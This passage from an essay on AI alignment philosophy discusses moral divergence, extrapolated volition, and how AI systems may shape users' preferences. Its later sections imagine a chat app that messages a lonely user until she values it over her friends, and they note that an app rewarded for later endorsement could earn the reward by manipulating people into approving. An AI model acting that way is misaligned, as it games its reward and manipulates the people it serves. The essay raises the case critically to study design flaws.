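In 2024, Joel Leibo and colleagues argued that moralities are local and need not converge. Suppose the people of a fishing village share every catch, because nobody knows whose nets will be empty tomorrow, while the merchants of a nearby city keep strict accounts. Neither group need be mistaken, so learning all the facts about the other may not change what either does. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It proposes helping a messy collection of people and organisations pursue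 many different goals, instead of deciding what one powerful machine should aim at.

Yudkowsky could reply that the villagers and the merchants might both want a world in which each place keeps its own customs. He guessed that people would choose a small set of background rules rather than have the machine manage every detail of their lives. It is much easier to agree on a few rules than on a whole morality. But the two groups may still fail to agree if the merchants think it is wicked not to keep accounts and want to stop the villagers sharing.

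Another defence is that people's extrapolated values can differ without refuting the underlying theory. Arbital's reference page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents that theory as an account of what "right" means. For each person at a given moment, it means whatever she would arrive at by extrapolating her present way of deciding. The page compares this to counting apples. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes someone see seven doesn't add an apple. Similarly, a pill that makes murder seem right to her doesn't make it right, because "right" still refers to what she would have concluded without the pill.

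On this theory, if Fred's extrapolated values differ from Steve's, the two men mean somewhat different things by "right", and each can still be mistaken about what he means. Such a difference would refute a theory like Smith's earlier one, on which all fully rational people would want the same things. But Arbital explicitly gives up the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade everyone. A machine that wants only to make paperclips may understand the argument perfectly and keep making them, because it was never trying to do what is right.

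The disadvantage is that moral disagreements can disappear. If Fred says that revenge is right and Steve says that it is wrong, both may be speaking the truth, because each means something different by these words. Likewise, if we truly say that Caligula ought to stop, he can truly deny it without contradicting us.

Divergence within one person is a more serious problem for the theory. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if all the facts about her still don't pick out a single set of values as hers. If two equally good procedures would lead Fred to different values, there is no single result for "right" to refer to. Arbital partly deals with this by including a person's own standards for telling valid arguments from things that merely change her mind, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. Those standards would exclude the pattern, but they may not settle which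 of two honest books Fred should read first.

A theory of what "right" means can be compatible with differences in people's values, but a machine that must act on the values people share may have no basis for action. Yudkowsky accepted that the machine should shut down in that case.

### Endorsing a change once it has happened

Yudkowsky's machine would model hypothetical changes in people before it acted, whereas the AI systems people already use may actually change them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and that people form all of them partly through the tools and media they use. An AI system designed to serve someone's preferences will therefore also help shape them. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate this influence so that people's values stay coherent, well informed and endorsed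 on reflection. They also want the influence to be protected against manipulation and to leave people more capable.

The timing of that endorsement matters a great deal. Suppose Ana values evenings with her friends at 70 and evenings with a chat app at 30. The app sends her messages whenever it detects that she is lonely. After a year, she values her friends at 20 and the app at 90, and she is glad of the change. If a designer measures reflective endorsement by her preferences at the end of the year, the change counts as endorsed.

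This measure makes reflection another outcome to predict. A company could study the first 1,000 users, find that 950 were glad of the change, and predict before Ana installed the app that she would probably be glad too. Even an excellent prediction wouldn't show that she had learnt anything about her friends. If the company rewarded the app for endorsement at the end of the year, the app could earn the reward by changing people until they approved of it.

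Kanwal and Tran's own evidence suggests that such approval is easy to produce. They cite studies in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were initially weak. The wording of the question also matters, since people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than how many die. Ana might therefore approve of the app partly because she had used it for a year and partly because of how the company asked.

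Asking her who she wants to be, as well as what she wants, would help. If she craves the app but says she doesn't want to be someone who neglects her friends, she hasn't fully endorsed the change. But a year of messages could also alter her idea of who she wants to be.

Manipulated preferences could therefore pass a test based only on how Ana feels at the end. Kanwal and Tran list protection against manipulation as a separate requirement, so they don't treat endorsement as sufficient. But the designer then has to define manipulation without relying on what she later approves of.

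He could ask her at the start of the year, as Arbital's pill example suggests. If he told her how the app worked and what she would come to prefer, she would probably refuse it. But this test would also block some changes for the better. A slaveholder in 1800 might have refused to open a book if he were told it would make him an abolitionist.

It might be better to ask people whether a way of changing their minds is fair, without telling them what they would end up believing. The slaveholder might agree that it was fair to have him read true accounts by people who had escaped from slavery, and Ana might say that it is unfair to send her messages when she is lonely. This question is close to Arbital's distinction between valid arguments and things that merely change minds, and it doesn't require a forecast of what either of them will later approve of. But their answers depend on their present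 standards of fairness, and the slaveholder might insist that nobody should listen to people who had run away.
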